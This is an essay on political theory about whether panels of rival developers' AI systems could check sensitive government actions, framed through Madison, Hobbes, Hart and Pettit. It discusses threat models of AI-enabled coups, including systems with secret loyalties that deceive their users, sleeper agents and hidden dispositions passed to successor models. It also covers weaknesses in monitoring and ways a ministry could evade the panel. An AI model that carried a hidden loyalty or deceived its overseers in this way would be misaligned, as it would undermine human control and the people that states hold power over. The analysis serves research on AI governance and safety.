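# Requiring AI systems from rival developers to agree before sensitive state actions

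## Madison's design and its AI counterpart

A concurrence rule lets an action go ahead only if all members of a panel, or a stated number of them, approve it. Juries that must reach a unanimous verdict work this way, as do vaults that open only when two officers turn their keys. Some writers on AI and government propose using AI systems from several independent companies to check one another and the officials who rely on them. A concurrence rule is the strictest form of this idea. It would require a government to get approval from a panel of AI systems, each from a different developer (the company or body that trains a system and governs how it behaves), before taking a sensitive state action. Sensitive state actions are those that can entrench or abuse power, such as emergency detention, domestic mass surveillance or the use of force against a country's own residents. The closest published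 proposals mostly stop short of requiring such approval, and call for governments to buy from several suppliers or for the systems to audit one another.

The obvious model for a binding version is the separation of powers in the United States Constitution. Its best-known defender is James Madison, a main drafter of the Constitution and later president. His design is meant to hold power in check without an apex, meaning an unchecked person or body with the final say over all the others. Whether a panel of AI systems could do the same depends first on what Madison thought a check consisted of.

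### What a check needs

Madison set out his view in *The Federalist*, essays that he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay published in New York in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the draft Constitution. Opponents complained that the draft mixed powers that a free government must keep apart. Madison accepted the principle. In *The Federalist 47* (1788) he called the gathering of legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny", whether one person or many held it, and even if voters had elected them. But he denied that the principle required complete separation. Its most famous exponent, the French writer Montesquieu, had taken the British constitution as his model, and in Britain the king could veto laws and appointed the judges, while one house of the legislature heard final appeals. Madison read Montesquieu as objecting only when those who held the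 whole power of one department also held the whole power of another. Madison then went through the state constitutions and found none that kept the departments wholly apart, even among those that declared they must be.

*The Federalist 48* (1788) goes further and argues that some overlap is necessary, because a department with no hold over the others cannot stop them when they overreach. Madison called constitutional boundaries that rely on people to respect them "parchment barriers". One of his two examples of their failure was Virginia, whose constitution expressly separated the three powers. Thomas Jefferson, who had governed the state, reported that the legislature ended up with all of them. Judges and executive officers depended on legislators for their livelihood, and some of them for staying in office, so they were unlikely to resist. Jefferson took no comfort in the assembly being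 elected, writing that "173 despots would surely be as oppressive as one".

Pennsylvania set up a council of censors to look for breaches of its constitution, and in 1783 and 1784 the council found many. The legislature had passed laws without first printing the bills for the public, violated the right to trial by jury, taken over executive powers and changed judges' salaries, which the constitution required to be fixed. The executive, itself a council with many members, had committed breaches too. Madison observed that its members took unauthorised measures more freely than a single officer would have, because none of them answered individually for what the body did and each drew confidence from the others' example. The same risk applies to any panel, since adding signatories to an order does not by itself make each of them more careful.

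*The Federalist 51* (1788) describes what would work instead. Hamilton also claimed the essay, but its modern editors attribute it to Madison on internal evidence. It argues that each department of government should have "a will of its own". For Madison, this mainly meant that the members of one department should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of another, and should not depend on that department for their pay. He allowed an exception for judges, because their work calls for special qualifications and their permanent tenure soon removes any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them.

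A separate will is useless without power, so those who run each department also need the constitutional means to resist the others and a personal motive to use those means. Madison wanted to tie each officeholder's interest to the rights of the office, so that an official who defended his own position would also defend the constitution, whether or not he cared about it. This is what he meant by "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition". The arrangement assumes that officials are about as selfish as most people, and it relies on their rivalry instead of better motives.

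Admirers of Madison's design tend to leave out two of his reservations. He called these devices "auxiliary precautions", which supplemented the primary control on government, its dependence on the people. He also had doubts about the most powerful of them, an absolute veto, even though it seemed the natural defense for a weak executive. He thought an executive might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might treacherously abuse it on extraordinary ones. The Constitution instead gave the president a qualified veto, which two thirds of each house of Congress can override.

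### Who had the last word

In *The Federalist 49* (1788), Madison described the three federal branches as "perfectly co-ordinate", so none could claim a higher right to settle the boundaries between their powers. But he thought the people stood above them. In *The Federalist 46* (1788), he rebuked critics for picturing the state and federal governments as rivals without any common superior, when the ultimate authority "resides in the people alone".

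Although the people were superior to the branches of government, Madison did not want them to act as a regular court of appeal. Jefferson had proposed that a popular convention meet to correct breaches of the constitution whenever two of the three branches called for one, each by a two-thirds vote. Madison agreed that the people should be able to intervene on great occasions, but he gave several reasons for doing this seldom. The proposal would not protect one branch if the other two combined against it. Frequent appeals would weaken the respect that institutions gain with age and stir up public passions. His greatest objection was that the legislators would usually win, because they were numerous and had friends and relations everywhere. They would probably also fill the seats of the convention, and so judge their own conduct.

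Madison came much closer to wanting a single final authority between the nation and the states. In an April 1787 letter to George Washington, a month before the Constitutional Convention opened, he proposed that the national government hold a veto over state laws "in all cases whatsoever". He wrote that republican governments still lacked a "disinterested & dispassionate umpire" between contending interests, and he hoped the veto might serve as one. According to the historian Jack Rakove's *James Madison and the Judicial Power*, the Convention replaced the veto with an early version of the clause that makes federal law supreme. It also rejected Madison's plan for a council of revision, in which the executive and the judges together would have examined bills before they took effect. In Rakove's account, policing the line between nation and states then fell by default to the Supreme Court.

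Madison was uneasy that courts generally decide last. He observed in 1788 that by refusing to execute a law they made the judiciary "paramount in fact to the Legislature", which nobody had intended and which could never be proper. He later softened, telling Jefferson in an 1823 letter that the Convention had meant the courts to be a final resort in relation to the states. In a December 1834 letter to an unknown recipient, he repeated that the three departments are co-ordinate and that each must interpret the constitution for itself, so whichever one a question reaches last will prevail. But he conceded that constitutional questions generally find their "operative decision" in the courts. *The Relevance and Irrelevance of James Madison to Faithful Constitutional Interpretation*, an essay published by the National Constitution Center, reads him as denying the last word to every branch, including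 the courts. That seems right as an account of his principle, but it is too strong as an account of what he expected in practice.

Still, a body that usually decides last is not necessarily above all checks. In the 1823 letter, Madison listed what he relied on to keep judges impartial: the Senate's part in appointing them, their oaths and terms of tenure, and the watchfulness of public opinion. His design had several final decision-makers, each for different kinds of question and each answerable to somebody. A panel of AI systems would have to meet the same standard, which is easier than ensuring that nobody ever decides last, whatever the force of Thomas Hobbes's objection that some unchecked power must stand above every check.

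### Power that nobody uses

Theories of liberty disagree about whether citizens are free under a government that has an unchecked power of detention but never abuses it. If freedom is the absence of interference, they are free as long as the government leaves them alone. The rival view, which political theorists call republican (unrelated to the American party), defines freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to anyone's unchecked power, even if its holder never uses it.

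The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Republicanism* gives the standard example of a slave with a kindly master. The master hardly ever interferes, and the slave can reduce the interference further by learning to read his moods. If freedom is simply the absence of interference, the slave becomes freer as he gets better at pleasing his master, which many people find absurd. Philip Pettit's *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* makes the same point with doors. Every door in front of a person may be open, but if a doorkeeper can shut any of them at will, the person passes through by permission. Pettit calls this standby control. Critics since William Paley in 1785 have argued that non-domination is only an obscure name for security against interference. Pettit replies that a very benevolent master also provides that security but is still a master. Republicans try to reduce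 the master's power, whereas older advice to princes tried to improve the ruler's character.

Republican theorists give two accounts of when a power counts as checked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the procedural account holds that a power stops being arbitrary when effective rules, known to everyone concerned, reliably control it, even across a wide range of changed circumstances. On the democratic account, the people subject to the power must control it themselves, directly or indirectly. A panel of AI systems might pass the procedural test if its refusals held up under pressure. It would fail the democratic test unless citizens had some control over the panel, which a company's control of its own product does not give them.

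### An order to detain

An example makes the two accounts easier to tell apart. Suppose a government has declared an emergency after a week of riots. The interior minister says an opposition organiser is planning more violence and asks for an order to hold her for thirty days without charge. The emergency statute has a concurrence rule, which requires three AI systems from three competing developers to approve the order.

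The ministry sends all three systems the same file, which contains the draft order, the statute, the constitution, a police report and intercepted messages. No system receives the others' answers. Each returns an approval or a refusal, with written reasons. If all three approve, the minister may sign but is not required to, and the organiser can still go to court afterwards. If any system refuses, the order has no legal force and the police may not act on it. The minister cannot override a refusal, but he can submit a new request with better evidence or have prosecutors bring an ordinary criminal charge. One weakness is that the ministry assembles the file, so all three systems judge the ministry's version of events.

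What any of the three systems does with that file depends on how people have shaped it. A developer first trains a model on a huge body of text and other data, which gives the model its general knowledge and many of its habits, including errors common in the data. The developer then refines the model in post-training, rewarding some kinds of answer and discouraging others. Much of what a system will refuse to do comes from this stage. Developers increasingly use post-training to improve ability as well, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of an international scientific assessment. Finally, the customer, in this case a government, gives the system instructions, and the developer decides how far they reach. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes a specification that gives the company's own instructions priority, followed by those of the business building on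 its model and then those of the individual user. Most of the guidelines in it are defaults that businesses and users can change. A smaller set are hard rules, which neither can override, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*. Under such a scheme, if the developer had made refusal a hard rule, a ministry could not simply instruct a system to approve every detention, though the developer could remove the rule.

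### Four arrangements that look alike

Several proposals use the language of multiple AI systems and mutual checks, but the detention order shows how little else they have in common.

In the loosest arrangement, the ministry holds contracts with all three developers and uses whichever system suits the task. This protects the state if one company fails, raises its prices or withdraws, but it does not protect the organiser. If one system declines to help draft the order, an official can use another, and having more suppliers makes it easier to find a system that will comply.

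In mutual auditing, one AI system examines another's work for errors or for signs of a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition, built into a system, to serve a particular person or group. It then reports its findings to an inspector or a legislature, by which time the organiser may have spent a week in a cell. Pennsylvania's council of censors conducted a thorough audit of this kind, but it documented the breaches after the legislature had committed them.

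A third possibility is that the three systems only advise. The minister must ask for their opinions before he signs, and perhaps publish them, but he may sign even if they all object. Advice can still restrain him, since a minister who ignores three written warnings has a harder time in court or at an election. But that restraint comes from judges and voters, so its strength depends on how well they can hold him to account.

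Of the four rules, only binding concurrence gives a refusal legal effect of its own. It is also the only one that puts an AI system in the position of one of Madison's departments, with partial control over another body's act. The panel can only withhold consent to a detention. It cannot order one, carry one out or try the organiser for a crime. *The Federalist 47* defends this sort of partial control.

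Two recent proposals use Madison's vocabulary for other purposes. *AgentCity* (2026) describes a platform for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) with three separate branches. Agents draft the rules, software executes them and humans adjudicate, and no branch can do another's job. This divides functions inside one platform, whereas a concurrence rule puts the same question to three rivals. In *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet treat advanced AI as a fourth actor in society, beside the people, the state and business, and ask how each of the four can check the rest. For emergencies they suggest automatic expiry dates on AI deployments and independent review boards that can revoke authorisations. Their scheme counts AI as a single actor, while a concurrence rule assumes that AI systems differ enough from one another to restrain a government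 that uses them all.

### Will, means and motive on the panel

That bet concerns Madison's first condition, a separate will. Three systems trained by three developers are, on paper, as well separated as branches appointed through three channels. But the developers may draw on the same data and copy one another's methods, so three approvals of the detention order could amount to one judgment given three times. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says that institutions built on humans have an inherently lower chance of such correlated failures. If rival systems often fail together, the panel may not have separate wills at all. The same doubt arises if the systems might side with one another, much as Madison feared that two branches might combine against the third, though under a unanimity rule a combination to approve must include every system.

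Systems that start with separate wills can also lose them. If the ministry chooses which systems sit on the panel, pays for them and can replace one that refuses too often, the panel depends on the ministry as Virginia's judges depended on the legislature. Madison could accept judges appointed by others because they then held office permanently. An AI system has no such tenure, since its developer can retrain or withdraw it at any time. The panel would therefore also lose its independence if the government could make all the developers comply.

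Arguments about the second condition, constitutional means, start from the absolute veto that the rule gives each system. Madison thought such a veto neither altogether safe nor sufficient. It may be insufficient because a system can approve an order it should have refused (a false approval), and unsafe because a system can block an order it should have approved (a false refusal). Requiring unanimity changes how often the panel as a whole makes each mistake. The veto may also exist only on paper. If the police obey the minister after a refusal, the statute sets a limit but does not enforce it. The argument over whether someone can still overrule the panel starts from this problem.

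Even people who agree that somebody should hold this veto dispute whether it should be a set of commercial products, when elected bodies and courts are available. Madison gave the sceptics some support. In *The Federalist 51*, he wrote that one way to protect a minority is to create a will in the community independent of society itself, as hereditary rulers claim to be. He judged this a "precarious security", because such a power may side with an unjust majority or turn on everyone. A panel that depended on neither the ministry nor the voters would be a power of that sort. Its independence would make it a good check on the minister, but would also free it from dependence on the people, which Madison considered the primary control on government.

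The third condition, a personal motive, fits AI systems least well. A senator who gives way to the president loses some of his own importance, and Madison counted on senators caring about that. None of the three systems has a career that suffers if it approves the organiser's detention. The most likely source of a motive is the developers, if competition between them gives each a reason to stand by a refusal. The other option is to do without a motive and train the systems to be disposed to refuse unlawful orders, an approach called law-following AI. This may work, but it relies on the systems' good character. Madison, who wrote that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary," based his design on the assumption that nobody could count on good character.

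## The case for requiring rival systems to agree

A ruler needs people to carry out his orders, which limits his power even without a written constitutional check like Madison's. Those people can refuse, stall, resign or talk to a reporter. The case for a concurrence rule begins with the prospect that AI systems will take over much of their work and remove this check.

### People who can refuse

During South Korea's constitutional crisis in 2024, several military commanders refused their orders. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a paper from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, says those refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe. Officials can also carry out an order slowly if they think it is unlawful. An automated workforce may neither refuse unlawful orders nor slow them down. This kind of automation has already begun. Anthropic's AI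 system Claude reportedly played a part in the American raid on Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and helped with targeting in the fighting with Iran.

In *Liberty by Design*, a short book on AI and democracy, Fisher (2025) lists about thirty "implicit guardrails", restraints that rest more on habit and circumstance than on law. For example, soldiers rarely agree to fire on their fellow citizens, police officers overlook offences when enforcing the law would be unjust, and a conspiracy becomes harder to hold together with every person who has to join it. Formal oversight also depends on such habits, since a committee often learns of wrongdoing only because a subordinate went around their boss.

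One of Fisher's examples is not a case of disobedience. He credits Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, with refusing to launch nuclear weapons in 1983, but Petrov had no order to launch. He was on duty when a warning system reported incoming American missiles, and he judged the report to be false. A government that automates might lose that kind of judgment too, and a panel of AI systems would need it as well as the capacity to disobey.

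Human refusal has never been dependable, as the history of massacres shows. It still matters, partly because leaders have to allow for the possibility. A general who doubts that his troops will shoot has a reason not to give the order, even if they would have obeyed.

### How a few people could seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest account of what might happen without that restraint. They consider AI systems that are better than the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. They argue that such systems would make coups easier even in established democracies, where military coups have been rare because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

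The most visible danger is called singular loyalty, in which a workforce of AI systems openly obeys one leader. This can happen without anyone planning a coup. In one scenario, a military under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots to replace soldiers. It trains them to follow both the law and the head of state but doesn't settle which comes first, so in some conflicts the robots obey the head of state. He can reasonably argue that they should, since he is often the formal commander of the armed forces. It is also hard to specify what a system should do instead when, for example, a court and a president disagree about what the law requires.

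A secret loyalty is harder to fight because nobody knows it is there. Forethought thinks the head of an AI company is the person most likely to create one. Suppose he has replaced most of his researchers with AI systems that obey him. He tells them to build the next generation to serve him while appearing to serve its users, and that generation builds the same disposition into its successor. Eventually a defence ministry tests one of the later systems, finds nothing wrong and buys it. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI models that conceal their aims until they can act on them. In 2025 Forethought judged such deception basic and easy to discover. It expected detection to become harder as AI took over AI research, because fewer people would be watching the work and outside auditors might have weaker AI systems than the company they were auditing.

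The third danger they describe can arise without a disloyal system inside the government. If only a few people have access to the most capable AI, they can use it to hack military systems, develop weapons in secret or find weak points in a constitution. The authors expect access to narrow. Rising training costs leave fewer companies able to compete in building the most capable systems, and a government might merge the remaining projects, citing security. Within a company, executives can demand unrestricted versions that their staff cannot use.

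These dangers compound because an executive with exclusive access to the best systems could plant loyalties that nobody else has the skill to find. Any estimate of the likelihood is guesswork. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent and called the number "very made up". The argument for precautions requires only that the chance be too large to ignore, because a ruler who no longer relies on human supporters might be impossible to remove.

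### Rivals as watchmen

A secret loyalty is more dangerous when one organisation supplies everything, so Forethought wants governments to buy military AI from several. Under what it calls balance of production, no single company would make enough of a country's autonomous weapons to enable a coup by subverting its own products. Forethought points out that if five manufacturers all used one AI developer's systems to design and pilot their weapons, that developer could subvert all five, so it also wants several AI developers behind the weapons. When discussing the risks of merging all AI development into one project, it adds that separate projects could deploy systems that monitor each other in high-stakes settings, which would limit the harm from any one project's secret loyalties.

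None of this gives an AI system a vote. The authors discuss military orders that need consent from people, not from AI systems. Orders to large groups of autonomous weapons would need approval from several officials, and perhaps a court could veto unlawful ones. The authors also want contracts that let AI companies and governments each veto especially dangerous projects, but a company's managers would exercise that veto, not its AI systems. Forethought's more recent policy paper takes a similar position. It suggests authorisation by several parties for autonomous weapons, and AI systems that follow the law, but does not call for rival systems to agree.

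Fisher relies on rivalry more heavily. He argues that a government cannot trust an AI system without checking how its developer trained it, and he expects that work to need AI auditors, which must themselves be vetted. He proposes a "trust relay", in which people vet the first highly capable systems while human engineers still build them and can still blow the whistle, and each trusted system then helps to vet its successors. Because one untrustworthy system could ruin such a chain, Fisher wants several chains, run by independent organisations, with every system auditing all the others. A loyalty planted in one company's system would have to escape detection by its rivals' systems, and the arrangement would fail only if every chain failed at once.

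Fisher's cross-check is still mutual auditing, because it does not make the government wait for rival systems to consent before it acts. He does want government systems to refuse unconstitutional orders, and he wants Congress to have its own AI to watch the executive's. He also asks, but does not answer, whether anyone can trust the people who weave the chains together.

The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of its online book *Gaming the Future*, directly makes the comparison with Madison. It describes the US Constitution as designed to avoid the worst outcomes rather than reach the best. Officials get the least power their jobs require, institutions pursue conflicting ends, and the resulting delays are worth having. The chapter advocates a similar arrangement for AI, with many specialised systems checking one another so that none can dominate. It quotes the engineer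 Eric Drexler's early suggestion that "AI systems can control AI systems".

This analogy both supports and undermines a concurrence rule. The chapter favours a framework whose members never have to agree on any one thing, whereas a concurrence rule requires all of them to agree before the state may act. The two are compatible only if the rule covers a few grave acts and lets everything else proceed without anyone's permission.

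### From watching to consent

The best reason to go further and make agreement binding comes from how coups succeed. In the AXRP interview, Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh's study of military coups. On Singh's account, soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side and avoid a bloodbath. Plotters therefore mainly need to persuade each soldier that the others have already accepted the new regime, which is why they seize radio stations. A minority can win this way if the majority hesitates. Davidson argues that if a tenth of a state's AI systems were secretly loyal to a plotter, and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis, that tenth would be enough for the coup to succeed.

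Variety among a state's AI systems is therefore weak protection if the honest ones are passive. Auditing is also weak because its findings may come too late. Under a concurrence rule, inaction blocks an order instead of letting it proceed. When an order needs three approvals, a system that cannot tell which side is acting lawfully stops the order by not approving it.

An example from the same interview comes closest to giving a rival's system this power. Davidson imagines a military robot containing two systems, trained separately by different companies. One system controls the robot, and the other can shut it down. This veto operates inside the machine, so a commander cannot simply disregard it as he might a statute. But the robot moves unless the second system intervenes, so the second system provides no check if it is passive. A concurrence rule would keep the robot still until both systems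 had approved.

People have suggested in informal, openly speculative online discussions that powerful AI systems should need agreement from independently developed systems before taking significant actions. These discussions do not single out acts of government. Applying this requirement to detention, domestic surveillance and the use of force at home goes further, and combines the fear of AI-enabled coups with Madison's idea that one branch of government should have partial control over another.

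Such a rule would restore only part of the check that is lost when AI systems replace people who could refuse orders. Thousands of people in a human army can refuse, even when their commander has not sought approval, whereas a panel of three AI systems adds a single point of refusal and can review only the orders submitted to it. Training the systems that carry out orders to refuse unlawful ones, as Forethought recommends, would help with orders that never reach the panel. The panel in turn offers some protection if those systems all come from a developer who has tampered with them.

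### One traitor or one shared mistake

Using several developers helps most when one of them has corrupted its own system. Suppose, in the case of the detention order, that the chief executive of one of the three companies has given its system a secret loyalty to himself, and the opposition organiser has been campaigning against the executive's data centres. The ministry submits a file with little evidence, and his system approves it. The other two systems were built by different staff with different data and code, so his tampering has not affected them, and if either refuses, the detention fails. He would have to corrupt both rival companies as well, without anyone at either one exposing him. Davidson says of his two-company robot that a secret loyalty in one system is no strong reason to expect one in the other, or to expect the two to collude. If the systems fail independently, the chance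 that they all fail together falls steeply with each one added.

The same loyalty could do more damage through refusal. A unanimity rule prevents one compromised system from authorising an action alone, but it also lets that system block any action. If the ministry wanted to detain the executive's accomplice, for example, the system loyal to the executive could prevent it by refusing. Requiring only two approvals out of three would remove that power, but would let two bad systems outvote a good one.

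Extra developers help least when all the systems share a fault. If the three developers trained their systems on the same legal commentaries, and those commentaries misread the emergency statute, all three systems may make the same error, and a fourth trained on them would probably make it too. A forged intercept in the ministry's file could also mislead every system at once. The shared fault may even be a secret loyalty. If all three developers used another company's AI to write their code or produce their training examples, a loyalty planted in that AI might spread to all three systems, just as one AI developer could subvert five weapons manufacturers.

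A panel helps less against singular loyalty the more developers the leader can influence. If one developer gives in to a president who demands obedience, refusals by the others can still block the action. But if he can impose the same demand on all of them, it could make all their systems comply, and adding developers achieves little.

### No one able to act at will

Writers on AI-enabled coups argue mainly from the harm that a coup would do. A republican, in Pettit's sense, could support requiring rival systems to agree even if no coup ever came. A ministry might, for example, rely on one developer's system to approve every emergency detention. Even if the minister and the developer's chief executive are both scrupulous, everyone's freedom from detention still depends on their goodwill. If the system defers to the minister, he can have anyone held whenever he likes. If it does not, the executive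 can have his staff retrain it until it does.

Under a concurrence rule, neither a minister nor an executive at one of the AI developers could have an organiser detained simply by deciding to. The minister would need approval from three systems he does not control. The executive would control only one of the three approvals and could not start the process. Training a single system more carefully would not protect the organiser in the same way, because she would still depend on its developer's choice not to undo the training, however well the system understood the law.

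Requiring rival systems to agree would prevent any one person from acting at will, but a minister and three executives acting together would have the same power over the organiser as before. The gain depends on how hard that alliance is to form and hide.

A veto also gives a developer power over people who need the state to act. If the organiser is planning violence, a developer who can block her detention has some control over the safety of her intended victims. The system's written reasons may not reveal a secret loyalty. Limiting the rule to extraordinary measures eases this problem, because police and prosecutors keep their ordinary powers after a refusal. This helps much less during an armed uprising, when those powers may be too weak and delay may lead to deaths.

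### What the rivals must have in common, and what they must not

The advocates' case holds only for systems with separate training, separate governance and comparable ability. Systems from different companies do not necessarily have separate training. Davidson specifies different "stacks", meaning the code, data and methods behind a system, and Fisher wants each system to have its own audited line of descent. Separate governance means, at a minimum, that no one person can direct more than one of the developers. Forethought therefore opposes merging AI projects into a single project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. It also wants power spread within each company, through independent boards and employees who keep some influence even after AI could replace them.

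The rival systems need comparable ability because a weak auditor misses what a strong system hides. Forethought says that mutual monitoring fails if one project has a large lead, because its rivals cannot check its systems. Forethought also expects that military leaders could use AI to craft justifications that persuade other AI systems to support a coup. A ministry could do the same with a detention file, so the panel's systems would have to match the ministry's AI in ability, as well as each other. The panel would also need enough computing power. In a story by Fisher, a president who wants a rigged system approved creates a shortage of computing power so that auditors in Congress cannot examine the system properly.

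The leading developers seem closely matched on published tests, since none of them now stays in front for long. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into a single index. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, led that index for about a year. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little more than three months.

The gaps are wider for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models would have an advantage on a panel because their developers could not withdraw or alter copies the panel already held. Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, by four months on average. It compares the difference in measured ability to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

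Scores on public tests may make trailing models look closer to the leading ones than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison using 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private tests, whose data outsiders cannot see. A real detention file is more like a private test, since no developer has seen it in advance.

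A lag of a few months is more worrying in a system that has to find a hidden loyalty in a rival's model than in one that reads police reports, where it might be tolerable. General measures of ability do not directly test the skill of finding hidden loyalties, and the published scores also miss unreleased models. Forethought noted that companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and warned that a few months could make an enormous difference once AI speeds up AI research. Today's rough equality among the leading developers could therefore end without outsiders noticing.

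The conditions also conflict with one another. In April 2025 Forethought noted that every frontier developer was based in the United States, so a panel chosen for ability alone would have consisted of companies under one government. A Chinese developer's system would be harder for the US government to control, but for that reason no American administration is likely to give it a veto over the use of force at home.

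## The case that someone still stands above the panel

If one of the three systems refuses to approve the organiser's detention, the order has no legal force. That protects her only if the minister cannot replace the system that refused, take detentions off the list of acts the panel reviews, or find police who will arrest her anyway. A person who could do any of these things would hold the power that advocates of a concurrence rule want nobody to have. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that every lasting state contains such a person or body, and that trying to do without one leads to civil war.

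### Hobbes's regress

Hobbes made this argument in two chapters of *Leviathan* (1651). In chapter 20, he admits that people can imagine many bad consequences of unlimited power, but he writes that anyone who wants to make a power smaller must submit to whatever can limit it, "that is to say, to a greater". In chapter 29, he argues that people who hold that the sovereign must obey the law place a judge over him with the power to punish him, and that judge becomes the new sovereign. If the judge must obey the law too, he needs a third person over him, and so on "continually without end", so a chain of checks ends only if it reaches someone whom nobody checks.

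The worry is much older than Hobbes. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), the economist Leonid Hurwicz traces it to the Roman author Juvenal, who thought it useless to set guards over a wife because the guards were no more trustworthy than she was. Plato, writing about five centuries earlier, was more hopeful and found it absurd that a city's guardians should need oversight.

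The panel's three systems check the minister, but they may be faulty or disloyal, so an inspectorate has to test them. Someone else then has to watch whoever appoints the inspectors and sets their budget. A sceptic may suspect that each new layer only moves the unchecked power to where the public is less likely to look for it.

The argument's weak point is the word "greater", which Hobbes needs to work like height. If Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, Carl cannot be taller than Ann, so every finite group has a member whom nobody exceeds. The ability to limit someone does not have to work that way. In rock, paper, scissors, each throw beats one of the others and loses to the other, so none is best. In government, a court can void a minister's order, a legislature can change the law that the court applies, and an executive with a veto can block the legislature's bill, so each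 branch can be limited by another and none is supreme.

Hobbes had an answer to this too. He condemned the doctrine that a state can divide sovereign power, because "powers divided mutually destroy each other". His example was Rome, where neither the senate nor the people claimed the whole power, which he thought led first to sedition and then to civil war. He did not accept counterexamples from practice as a refutation. If people everywhere built their houses on sand, he wrote, it would not follow that they ought to. He could therefore accept that powers sometimes form a circle and still predict that no circle would last.

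That prediction applies more strongly to bodies that share the power to command than to a panel. If two bodies can both give orders to the police, they may give opposite orders, and the police must choose a side. The three AI systems can only withhold approval. When they disagree, the organiser stays free, and the disagreement turns violent only if someone who commands armed men refuses to accept that outcome. A veto fixes the result of a deadlock in advance, though during an uprising that result may be a bad one.

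### Law without a supreme commander

In *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart rejected the theory that laws are the commands of a sovereign, and denied that a legal system needs anybody at the top. As Pettit explains in *Popular Sovereignty and Constitutional Democracy*, Hart divided law into primary rules, which tell people how to behave, and secondary rules, which give officials or citizens the power to develop and apply them. In his account, the secondary rules exist because people accept them, expect one another to follow them and penalise those who do not, rather than because a higher authority imposes them. Hart thought acceptance by officials mattered most.

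On this view, the regress stops at a shared practice. Suppose every custody officer asks for three approvals before locking anyone up under the emergency statute, because the other officers do and a judge will otherwise release the prisoner. A minister may announce that approvals are no longer necessary, but little changes until thousands of officers and judges go along. None of them is supreme or can change the practice alone.

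Pettit thinks Hart gave up too much. He accepts, with Hobbes, that every working state needs a single bearer of ultimate authority, but he thinks this can be the state as a whole rather than one of the bodies within it. In *Dispersing Power within the State* (2024), which draws on his book *The State* (2023), he borrows a story from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle about a visitor who has seen all the Oxford colleges and then asks to see the university. The university consists of the colleges working together under common rules. Pettit argues that voters, legislators, ministers and courts similarly make up the sovereign together, with none of them supreme, provided that their rules yield a coherent body of law.

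Earlier writers had described such a circle at work. Montesquieu praised Britain because the two houses of its legislature could veto each other, the executive could restrain both, and the legislature could restrain the executive. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that the parts of the British government formed "a mutual check upon each other". Pettit points out that Britain and the United States functioned well in the eighteenth century under the kind of constitution Hobbes had thought unworkable. A follower of Hobbes could reply that the American version broke down in 1861.

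The philosopher Christopher Zurn (2024), in *Philip Pettit*, a review of *The State*, objects that Hart's attack on the command theory also counts against Pettit's sovereign, which is still a commander that nobody commands. This objection matters little for the panel, because Hart and Pettit agree that no single office has to stand above the rest. The organiser needs to know whether any one person within the state can lock her up, and that doesn't depend on whether philosophers call the whole state sovereign.

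Pettit partly concedes Hobbes's point about efficiency. He attributes much of the gridlock in Washington to a radical scattering of power, and he tentatively prefers the Australian arrangement, in which a government with a parliamentary majority makes policy while courts, an electoral commission, an audit office and other specialised bodies keep watch. A panel that dealt only with detention, surveillance and force at home would fit among those bodies more easily than one with a general veto over government.

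### Members that others can edit

The circles that Montesquieu and Pettit describe consist of people. A president can threaten a judge, promote him or wait for him to retire, but cannot directly change the judge's view of detention. A developer can do roughly that to an AI system by retraining it or changing its instructions, and whoever runs the computers can swap one version for another. The system has no comparable power over them.

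One should therefore test whether a circle is real by looking at who can alter each system. If three separate companies each control one system, the panel is in effect three companies that can block a ministry, and courts and legislators can act against any of them. That circle may hold. If all three systems run in a data centre that the interior ministry manages, the ministry is checking itself, however different the systems were when they were installed.

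Editing an AI system is also harder to detect than older kinds of pressure. A judge who gives in to a threat knows about it and may tell a reporter, but an edited system can keep its name, its style and most of its answers, so that outsiders don't notice the change.

The statute also has to define how to count a system that has been switched off. If its silence counts as a refusal, anyone who can cut the power can veto every detention. If the other two systems may decide without it, the same person can switch off a system that is about to refuse. Counting silence as a refusal is safer for the organiser, but it gives officials a good reason to demand an exception for technical failures, and someone will then control that exception.

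Automation weakens Hart's reply as well. A practice among thousands of custody officers is hard to change because each officer would have to change. If copies of one program do their work, a single update could change the practice overnight. The economists Guimaraes and Sheedy (2017) ask in *Guarding the guardians* how anyone can restrain the powerful when nobody stands above them. In their model, rulers can bind themselves to laws by sharing power, because more people then profit from the existing order and want to defend it. An AI system has no such stake, so any defence of the panel must come from people, such as judges, the developers' staff or the organiser's supporters.

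A circle of oversight that includes software can survive, but only if everyone who can edit a member answers to someone they can neither edit nor dismiss.

### Eight places to apply pressure

An official who wants to detain the organiser may be able to do so without tampering with the AI systems. The simplest method is to control the list of actions that require their approval. If he alone wrote the list, he could remove emergency detention from it. He could also leave detention on the list and evade the rule, by calling a locked hotel "protective accommodation" or, if approval is required only for detentions of four days or more, by ordering ten detentions of three days each.

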